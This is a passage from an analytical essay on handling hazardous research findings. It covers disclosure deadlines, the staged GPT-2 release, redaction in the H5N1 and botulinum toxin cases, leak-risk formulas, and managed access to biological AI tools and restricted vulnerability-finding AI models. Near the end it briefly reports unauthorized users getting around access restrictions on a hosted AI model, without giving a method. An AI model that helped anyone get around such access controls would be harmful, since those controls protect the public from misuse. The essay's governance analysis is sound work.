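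A shorter deadline helps only if the patch also comes sooner, because the researcher reveals the flaw herself when the deadline passes. If patches and rediscoveries arrive at random, at average rates of f and r a year, the chance that the patch comes first is f/(f + r). If AI doubles the speed of both, that chance stays the same and a deadline half as long would be enough. The danger is that AI speeds up rediscovery but not repair, which would lower the chance that the patch comes first.

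Volunteer maintainers may well be falling behind on repairs. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its models find in open-source software listed 5,087 reports sent to maintainers by 2 November 2026, of which 629, or about 12%, were known to be patched. That percentage understates the work done, because many reports were recent and 3,225 had gone out without outside review and may include false alarms. But Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, writes that his processes are "bursting at the seams". Anthropic also admits that some serious flaws had passed its old 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days, though a deadline puts little pressure on maintainers if the researcher doesn't keep it.

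Critics expect shorter deadlines to do harm. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero they feared that an immediate cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, pull effort away from worse flaws that had no deadline, and lead some companies to give up on deadlines they could not meet. Silvanovich chose a gradual schedule for these reasons.

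Project Zero now claims that LLMs greatly reduce the effort needed to turn a published report into a working attack. This weakens the team's earlier argument, a good one at the time, that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. Building an attack from a report took so much further effort that anyone able to do it could find flaws of their own. If both skilled and less skilled attackers can now act on a published report within hours, each missed deadline harms users more than it did in 2019.

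On balance, the 2026 evidence strongly suggests that software embargoes have become less reliable, but it offers little support for any particular embargo length. The useful length also depends on the software. Bagnall points out that some programs update themselves unnoticed, while other systems need engineers working full-time to plan upgrades. He adds that if LLMs make it easy to build an attack from a patch, it matters more that everyone patches at the same time, which requires some secrecy beforehand.

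### When there is no patch

Delaying publication works unusually well for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, published by a researcher in 2003, that let anyone with the key to one door in a building work out the key to every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, so a 90-day delay would have achieved almost nothing unless owners around the world had replaced theirs in that time.

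They expect many misuses of AI to resemble the locks. Criminals have already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Nobody can change that habit in a month, and most people would not want to give it up.

The best-known experiment with delayed publication in AI is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the larger versions because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news and fake reviews. It then released those versions in stages, from smallest to largest.

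| Date in 2019 | Released by | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | 124 million |
| May | OpenAI | 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI | 774 million |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University | 1.5 billion (replication) |
| 5 November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |

Outsiders began rebuilding the withheld model within months. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt it and planned to release his version. He changed his mind after talking to people in the field, and his model turned out to be weaker than the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students, published theirs. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 and wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same. Their release ended the delay in practice after about six months, 75 days before OpenAI released the original.

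OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study the model, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports what they learned. Readers in one survey gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the last stage of the release added little persuasiveness. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. A detector identified the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

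Many researchers had criticised OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 from the start. Some called it futile, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan compared the delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed. That comparison assumes that OpenAI was waiting for a patch, but it was mainly waiting to understand the risk. Releasing slightly larger models in turn was a sensible way to do that, because each release let outsiders test a model slightly weaker than the next one.

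The absence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked. The model may never have been dangerous enough to matter, or the people who might have misused it may have found human writers cheaper. The delay gave the company better information before it took an irreversible step, with a moderate loss of openness. It did much less to improve defences, and by August the company no longer controlled whether the public had a model of that size.

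### Research withheld by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing disaster, went much further. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This reversed the usual practice, in which scientists publish their results unless they have a reason to withhold them.

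Soares worried that a deeper understanding of how AI systems work would also help others build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Nobody could tell in advance which ideas would have that effect. He also wanted researchers to think freely, without checking whether each new idea was safe to share, and he wanted to save them the considerable time it takes to write for outsiders. The last two reasons would apply even if none of the research were hazardous.

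Under the policy, other scientists could not correct mistakes in work they never saw or build on the parts that were right. Donors had to judge the institute largely on trust, and job applicants could not read the research they would be joining. MIRI still published some of its other work, including Scott Garrabrant's mathematical theory of *Finite Factored Sets* in 2021.

The policy had mainly covered a research programme begun in 2017. In December 2020 Soares reported that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By January 2024 MIRI was prioritising policy work and public communication over technical research.

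Secrecy may not have caused the failure. The problem was extremely hard, and many open research programmes fail too. Outside critics might have spotted the weaknesses sooner, but so little of the work was published that it is hard to know. It is just as hard to know whether the policy prevented any harm, since that depends on whether the withheld ideas would have helped anyone build more powerful systems. If they would not have, MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy for no benefit. The delay also had no end date, so the results were not generally released when the programme failed. A researcher who has a similar idea today may spend years finding out why it doesn't work.

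## Which parts can be left out, and can others fill them in?

A researcher who doesn't want to keep a whole finding secret for years can publish part of it and withhold the rest. The published part must still serve its purpose, whether that is to warn people, advance a treatment or let others check a claim, and readers must find the withheld part hard to reconstruct from it. Aird and Shovelain advise thinking carefully about reconstruction before choosing this response. Usefulness needs as much thought, because a paper with everything hazardous removed may no longer help anybody.

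The published part of a paper can make a missing detail much easier to find. Suppose a reader knows which detail is missing, can list N equally likely candidates, and tries them one at a time. He will need (N + 1)/2 trials on average. With 200 candidates and two weeks per trial, his search will take almost four years on average. If a remark elsewhere in the paper rules out all but ten candidates, the average falls to 11 weeks. The author therefore has to examine what she leaves in as closely as what she takes out. Leaving out a detail may also stop some readers but not an expert, who starts with a shorter list and may run each trial faster.

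### What can a researcher leave out?

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers can choose separately whether to release their basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Researchers in other fields have similar choices, and leaving out each part has its own drawback.

| Withheld part | Cost to other researchers | Cost to defenders | How others might fill it in |
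|---|---|---|---|
| Data, such as a genetic sequence | They cannot check the analysis | They cannot design tests or treatments that depend on the data | Collect the data again |
| Methods | They cannot repeat the experiment | They cannot judge how easily an attacker could repeat it | Try the field's standard techniques |
| Code, trained models and tools | They must rebuild them before testing the claims | They cannot try their defences on the real system | Rebuild them from the description |
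| The most dangerous application | Little, if the main result stands without it | They may not know that they need a defence | Think of it themselves |

Leaving out code and tools mainly hinders less skilled people, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that these include defenders. They add that the published part often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply. Others can also fill in what was left out, as when two students built their own version of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model from what the company had disclosed.

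Omitting the most dangerous application hinders science the least, but it protects people only until someone else thinks of that application. It also suits some papers far better than others. An engineer who reports a faulty sensor can easily leave out how someone might exploit the fault, but a paper whose main point is that a virus could become more dangerous has no harmless main result to publish.

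### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known dispute over partial release concerned two papers of that second kind. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Until these experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

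Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. The board had supported publication of the 1918 influenza papers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, its members studied the data for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of e-mails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work.

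The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements on the case. In one, members of the board explain that their recommendation was unanimous and the first of its kind in the life sciences. They thought most of the public benefit came from the general result, because it showed governments that a natural H5N1 pandemic was possible and gave them a reason to prepare. They judged the possible harm from the details to be "of unusually high magnitude". Their advice did not bind the researchers or the journals.

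Opponents disputed that the shortened papers would be useful or hard to fill in. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the specific mutations to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but a general warning would not tell them what to look for. Kawaoka argued in an interview with *Science*, quoted in The Manitoban, that redaction would hinder legitimate scientists "while failing to provide a barrier to those who would do harm". Erasmus Medical Center said in a statement reported by WHQR (2011) that confidentiality was almost impossible when hundreds of researchers and governments needed the data.

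Declan Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to redact the two avian flu papers, but only if the US government found a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them influenza researchers, to look for a solution. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They had to work out who would qualify for the full versions, which organisation would decide, how the files would be sent, and whether so many recipients could keep them confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, so redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

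Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the authors had removed, since the methods were not new. That was a good reason, but they had also just read the full versions, and a gap looks easy to fill to someone who already knows the answer. The group was also not neutral. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, and Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), thought that the heavy involvement of scientists and the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing viruses would tilt the meeting against restrictions. Two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute that had funded the studies.

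The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority had come to think that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help surveillance, and that other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly, and that existing surveillance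 was too slow to benefit much from the details. Even the majority wanted Fouchier to keep leaving out anything that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

On 20 April Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, accepted the advice and announced that the papers could be published in full (Medical Xpress, 2012). Both appeared later that year.

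The outcome is weaker evidence about whether redaction works than it might seem. The board reversed its advice largely because most members had come to think the danger was smaller and the benefit larger. Nobody asked a capable outsider to fill in the redacted papers, so nobody learned how long it would have taken. The redaction also came late. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wanted stricter safety rules for such research, told Butler that many influenza researchers had already seen the papers, so restricting them would achieve little.

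The dispute gives much stronger evidence about how useful the remaining material is. When defenders need the withheld details, it is hard to keep leaving them out unless the researcher has another way to deliver them. At its March meeting, four months after the first recommendation, the board learned that the government had still not found such a way.

In November 2012 the board tried to describe in advance which H5N1 research might call for redaction, delay or limited distribution. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four features:

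- The research makes a virus more transmissible or more harmful, with a risk of substantial harm to populations.
- The harm could come in the near term.
- Defences are missing, scarce or weak.
- Misuse would take little or no further information, and only expertise and materials that are easy to obtain.

A study need not have all four, and the board admitted that each one takes judgement. The list helps identify papers that are dangerous to publish in full, but a researcher still has to ask whether a shortened paper would be safer. Cutting the methods from even the most dangerous paper achieves little if readers can find them in standard textbooks.

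### A toxin without its sequence

A year after the bird flu papers came out, another group left out a much more specific piece of information. In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, in more than 40 years. The team found it through a case of botulism in a baby, and available antitoxins did not neutralise it in their tests. They published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could make it in a laboratory before an effective antitoxin existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

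The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database. Its editors made an exception and planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin. Fouchier objected that the team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything, and asked Helen Branswell, a health reporter, "Why rush now?" David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the discovery was important enough to share with the scientific community. Hooper had the better argument, because a warning about an untreatable toxin is much less useful once a treatment exists.

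But other laboratories could not check the warning. Without the sequence, they could not compare the toxin with known types to see whether it was new. In 2014 Eric Johnson, who had studied these bacteria for decades, wrote to the journal about the "purported" new type in a letter titled *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*. Other laboratories also needed the bacterium itself to test antitoxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years to receive it, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014).

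CDC scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin eventually tested the toxin and found that the antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile worked against it in mice and cultured cells. They concluded that the toxin was a variant of a known type. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been less potent, though she called this a guess. The Food and Drug Administration knew of the early results and published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the discovery became public.

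The original concern had some basis. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016), in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*, found that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin only in large excess, and argued for stronger ones. Two of the researchers had helped to discover the toxin, so they had some stake in its being unusual. Their finding is compatible with the CDC's, because an antitoxin can work and still be improved on.

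Leaving out the sequence worked well as a barrier to reconstruction. A genetic sequence is a long string of details that nobody can deduce from a description of what the toxin does, and only a few laboratories had the bacterium that carried it, so the published paper did little to help anyone recover the sequence. But the omission also made the paper less useful, because it hid some of the evidence that would have shown whether secrecy was necessary. The team's fear rested on a test result that others could not easily repeat, and that fear was then a reason to withhold the sequence from them.

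Keim, by then the former chair of the US biosecurity board, drew a similar lesson in a commentary that CIDRAP described. He praised the team and the journal for publishing the warning without the dangerous detail, but thought the team should have supplied the bacterium to other laboratories sooner and shared the sequence in confidence. Because it did not, other scientists had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date on which the team must release it. Either would stop a team from using security, intentionally or not, as a reason to keep rivals away from its data.

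### What could young physicists work out?

A genetic sequence is hard to deduce, but a weapon design follows partly from laws of nature that anyone can study. By the 1960s governments had, in effect, released part of their nuclear knowledge. Everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and much of the physics was in print, but the designs were secret. The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore tested whether capable outsiders could work out a design by having physicists try it using only open sources.

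Livermore began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in March 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. According to the National Security Archive, they could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information, and they communicated with their oversight committee only in writing. The managers wanted to keep a raised eyebrow or surprised expression from revealing that the physicists were on the right track. In terms of the search described earlier, one such hint could have ruled out many candidates at once.

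The project was supposed to take a year but lasted from the spring of 1964 to April 1967, although the physicists worked part-time and spent only about three person-years in all. They believed they had two advantages over the scientists who built the first bombs: they knew a bomb could work, and they could read a large technical literature published since 1945. Redacting the design itself could not have removed either advantage.

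In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) warned against citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Livermore's own reviewers ran more detailed calculations, got results that differed from some of the physicists' numbers, and called confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Censors have removed most of the rest of their critique. The only public evidence Wellerstein found that the design would have worked was one participant's memory, decades later, of being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

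Documents released since then weaken his objection a little. A State Department notice from the time called the design "workable", and James Frank, the Livermore physicist who edited the project's report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Both are summaries by government insiders, and the calculations behind them are still secret. These accounts support the claim that the physicists made a lot of progress, but they cannot show how far the physicists were from a reliable weapon.

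The three years are not a reliable estimate of the typical time either. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. Less able people might have taken much longer or failed. But the team chose the harder of two basic designs partly because it was more interesting. Livermore's reviewers noted that a real government might care more about quick results, so a determined state could have finished sooner. The experiment also did not test the practical skills of manufacturing a weapon, which Frank thought were much harder to pass on than facts on paper.

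When the US government declassified the report, it withheld the design and the list of open publications that the physicists had consulted. Although each publication was already public, the list would have shown readers which ones mattered. A researcher who cuts a method from her paper should also check whether her references point to it.

### Can AI systems supply the missing steps?

The Livermore physicists had to become familiar with the published literature. An AI system can already draw on much of it and can keep reading without tiring. The clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from software. A security patch is a kind of partial release, since the maintainers publish the correction but may not explain the flaw. If Project Zero is right to assume almost no delay between a patch and an attack, leaving out the explanation now conceals very little.

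The evidence in biology is less direct. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that language models helped novices with computer-based tasks. Some steps that an author might cut, such as choosing a standard technique or planning an analysis, take similar skills. But completing set tasks is different from restoring a step that someone has deliberately removed, and it does not show that a novice could carry out the step in a laboratory.

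Under the search model, software and biology might differ because of how candidates are tested. A language model can shorten the list of candidates in either field by ranking the likely ones first. In software, it can often test them too, within minutes and at little cost. In biology, a person usually has to test each candidate with real materials, so a better list saves time but still leaves testing to do. If an AI system reduced 200 candidates to ten, a biologist who needed two weeks for each would still spend 11 weeks on average, while a programmer might finish the same morning.

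Leaving out the difficult step is meant to stop readers who could apply a finding but not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this group to gain most from publication. If an AI system can supply the missing step, the shortened paper may help these readers almost as much as the full one, and other scientists will have lost the details for little gain in safety.

Before publishing, a researcher can test whether others could fill in what she left out. She can give the shortened draft to a skilled colleague who has not seen the full result, and to a capable AI model that she can run without exposing the draft, and ask each to supply the missing part. If either succeeds quickly, the omission offers little protection. If both fail, she has learned only that the gap is hard to fill today. The paper will remain available as AI models improve, so a missing part that takes difficult reasoning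 to work out now may become easier to supply later.

### When does leaving something out work?

Omission works best when the missing part is hard to find and the published part does not point to it. Details that someone can obtain only through slow or expensive physical work are good candidates. Omitting a step that follows from textbook knowledge gives little protection, however dangerous the step looks, because the people most able to misuse it are also the most able to work it out.

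A researcher who leaves out a hazardous part also has to remove the clues to it, which may be in the references, a supplementary file, an earlier draft or a conference talk. An obvious gap can also draw attention, like the clumsy concealment that Bostrom describes. She can reduce this risk by writing a paper that is complete without the hazardous part, as Esvelt suggested for the horsepox vaccine. If her claims depend on what she has removed, she should say so and accept the attention, because otherwise readers will trust a result they can't check.

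Leaving out part of a paper doesn't help if the people who would build a defence need that part. Withholding a genetic sequence, for example, hinders a vaccine designer as much as an attacker. The researcher then needs a secure way to share the withheld part with selected people, and should arrange it before submitting the paper, while few others have seen the full version.

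## Who should be told when the public should not?

A researcher who keeps a finding from the public can still share it with a restricted audience. Whom she should choose depends on whether she wants advice on how dangerous the finding is or wants people to build a defence against it.

An adviser should have sound judgement and little to gain from the answer, and often needs only a rough description. The engineer who found the faulty sensor could ask an adviser how much harm false readings at a water-treatment plant might do, without saying which sensor is faulty. The company that makes the sensor needs the model number, the temperatures and her measurements, because it has to reproduce the fault to correct it. Although two or three advisers may be enough, the number of defenders she has to tell depends on how the fault can be fixed. If the company can fix every sensor remotely, she doesn't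 need to tell anyone else, but if each plant has to replace its own, every operator has to know.

Using the same people as advisers and defenders can distort the advice, because defenders may want the details for their own work, as the influenza researchers at the 2012 Geneva meeting might have. Consulting advisers first is usually better, partly because they can help choose the defenders. But if attackers are already exploiting a weakness, a week of consultation may do more harm than sharing the details with a badly chosen recipient.

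### Starting with three people

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a way of choosing advisers in a podcast interview released in 2017. His example was a forecast. Suppose someone learned, from the combined opinion of skilled forecasters, that AI with general human-level intelligence would probably be possible within ten years. Critch's advice, for her or for anyone else whose idea might do harm, was to hold off on publishing it. Instead she should:

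1. Find three close, trusted people who reason well about the risk of human extinction.
2. Ask them to think about the consequences and about whom to tell next.
3. After a day or a few days, widen the circle a little and see whether the new people notice other problems.
4. Continue until it becomes clear that the idea is harmless, or until the group works out how it is dangerous and what to do about it.

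Critch took the procedure from software companies, which often release a new feature to a few users first in case it crashes the network. He wanted people to follow it even when they were only slightly worried. If 100 people each have an idea with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, each could reasonably think her own idea was almost certainly safe. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ideas causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

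The procedure takes little effort, since many worries will end with the first conversation. But unlike a faulty product feature, an idea can't be withdrawn once it has been shared, so each widening of the circle is irreversible. Close friends also tend to think alike, and if each of them suggests the next people to tell, the circle may grow for some time before it includes anyone who disagrees. The researcher can reduce these problems by including someone from outside her field early on, and by agreeing with each person beforehand on what they may pass on.

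Organisations that handle secrets every day rely more on fixed rules than on friendship. The UK's Ministry of Defence, for example, shares classified information only with people who need it for their work. A central office can also decide how secret each document is, so that individual researchers don't have to judge every case. A full system like this is too much work for a small research group, but the group can still write down who has seen what.

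### How likely is a leak?

Suppose that each of n recipients leaks a finding with probability p, independently of the others. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each person leaks | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
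| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |

Telling ten times as many people leaves the chance of a leak about the same if each person is a tenth as likely to leak, at least while that chance is small. Each person's probability of leaking, p, has to cover the whole time the secret matters. If each of ten people has a 1% chance per year of leaking, the chance of a leak within five years is about 39%.

In practice, leaks are not independent, because recipients may keep their files on the same server, hire the same contractor or talk to each other. A hint from one may also convince another that the secret is already out. If a shared system leaks with probability c and each of n recipients independently leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ. With c = 5% and p = 1%, that is about 14% for ten people and 8% for three. Shortening the list cannot bring the risk below 5% while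 the system is in use, so once the list is short enough, securing the files reduces the risk more than removing names.

The simple formula can also overstate the risk when leaks are not independent. If each recipient's 1% chance of leaking comes entirely from one weakness they all share, either every copy leaks or none does, and the chance of a leak among 100 people is 1% rather than 63%.

Misjudging n and p may well matter more than any of this. Recipients tell assistants, managers and lawyers, so n is larger than the number of people on the researcher's list. She also tends to tell the people she trusts most first, so p rises as the list gets longer.

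### Managed access to biological AI tools

Personal trust can be enough when sharing a hazardous tool with three colleagues, but not with thousands of strangers. Biologists face this problem with AI tools that predict how proteins, genomes and other biological molecules behave, or that design new ones. A tool that helps researchers make a vaccine against a virus might also help someone make the virus more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the models.

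The most detailed plan for such controls comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone do harm, then sets different conditions for two kinds of access. Users with the full model can run it on their own computers, change it and copy it, while users with access through an application programming interface (API) send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

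| Risk level | Example | Who gets the full model | Who gets access through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many forms of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
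| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

The proof that users must give grows with the risk:

- To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user passes an automatic check of her e-mail address or telephone number and shows that she belongs to a relevant institution or group.
- To show that she has a reason for access, she also confirms her identity, for example on a video call or with a government document, and shows that she is part of the scientific community, for instance through publications.
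- To show that she has a specific project, she supplies evidence such as a grant document, or the host contacts a colleague who knows about her plans.

Companies that make synthetic DNA already check their customers in similar ways, and they check the riskiest orders more thoroughly than this. An AI tool produces only information, so anyone who wants to use a dangerous design still has to get it made.

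Access through an API moves the conditions down by one level because the developer keeps control. She can watch for unusual patterns of requests, block some requests and shut out a user who breaks the rules. Once she has released the full model, users can remove its safeguards and she can't get it back. Carter and Butchello would therefore use licences to forbid recipients of level 3 and level 4 models from passing them on. Releasing only part of a model may not help, because a skilled user with enough computing power can rebuild the whole model from the code and the training data.

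The checks will probably stop casual misuse more reliably than misuse by a determined insider, since a university e-mail address shows where someone works but little about what they intend. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point and acknowledge that nobody has established the best way to assign risk levels. They developed the guidance from interviews and a workshop with experts. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a scheme is workable, but it can't show whether the scheme would prevent misuse.

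*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions do more of the work of vetting users. The proposal borrows from money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. A university would vouch for each of its researchers, and misuse by one of them could damage its reputation and its access to the models. The model's host would then compare what users do with what they said they would do. A vaccine developer who generated virus-like sequences would pass a review, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, would have to explain why they needed such sequences. This is a good use of a university's knowledge of its own staff, but like any such scheme, it only works for models that stay on a host's computers.

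### Limiting access to pathogen data

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. On that view, restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download the same data and train another. For this reason, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data while leaving almost all other biological data open.

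*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by some of the same researchers, gives a fuller plan with five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels cover data that could teach a model increasingly dangerous things about viruses. BDL-1 data call for managed access with a record of who used them, BDL-2 for proof of identity, and BDL-3 for approval of the particular use. BDL-4, which concerns viruses made more dangerous than their natural forms, adds screening in advance.

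For the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and reviewers would check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY, a service in England, already handles health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such an environment would take far more computing power than most health studies, and the preprint proposes public funding so that small laboratories can afford to take part.

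Part of the evidence that data matter comes from two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left out certain viral data, and the models did worse on tasks involving such viruses. But Evo 2's predictions improved when researchers trained it further on the kind of viral sequences its developers had excluded. So a developer who leaves out public data can't stop someone else from adding them later. That is a good reason to concentrate on new data, as Bloomfield and colleagues do, but their scheme would therefore do nothing about data already in circulation.

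Critics doubt even the more limited aim. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts expect restrictions to slow science and international cooperation. It adds that others question whether excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models learned to generalise well from less sensitive data.

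Outbreaks are another difficulty. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how the scheme would have worked in the first days of that pandemic. The preprint proposes lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This should work once everyone agrees that there is one, but the earliest data may be the most valuable, and scientists may need them to find out whether the outbreak is significant.

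### AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic charged for use of the model but promised up to $100 million in credits towards the cost.

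These restrictions applied to a capability as well as to information. A partner who uses the model does not learn how to build it, and Anthropic can end the partner's access. But the flaws the model finds are ordinary information hazards, and a partner still knows about them after losing access. Restricting the model therefore slows the production of hazardous information but does not control what happens to it afterwards.

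Anthropic chose the recipients for their role as defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most of them could affect over 100 million people. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, so it used the restriction to allow time for repairs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only three months later, which suggests that the head start may have been shorter than Anthropic had hoped.

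Within weeks of the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got around the restriction on the day the model was announced and had used the model regularly since. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that they had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. An estimate of leak risk that counted only the chosen partners would have missed this route. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* recounts that an error in Anthropic's publishing system had also revealed the model's existence early by exposing descriptions of it.

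Anthropic later moved from giving access to a chosen list towards taking applications. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model to the public under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, they must supply details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of their work, and a statement that they have suitable security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the tier called Defense.

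OpenAI split access in a similar way in September 2026. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies let the public use most of a model's capabilities and check the people who want the rest, much as Carter and Butchello recommend for biology.

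A hosted model also leaves its users dependent on the host and on the host's government. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 under export controls, and the company later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Defenders who had built their work around the model lost access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### Who decides who gets in?

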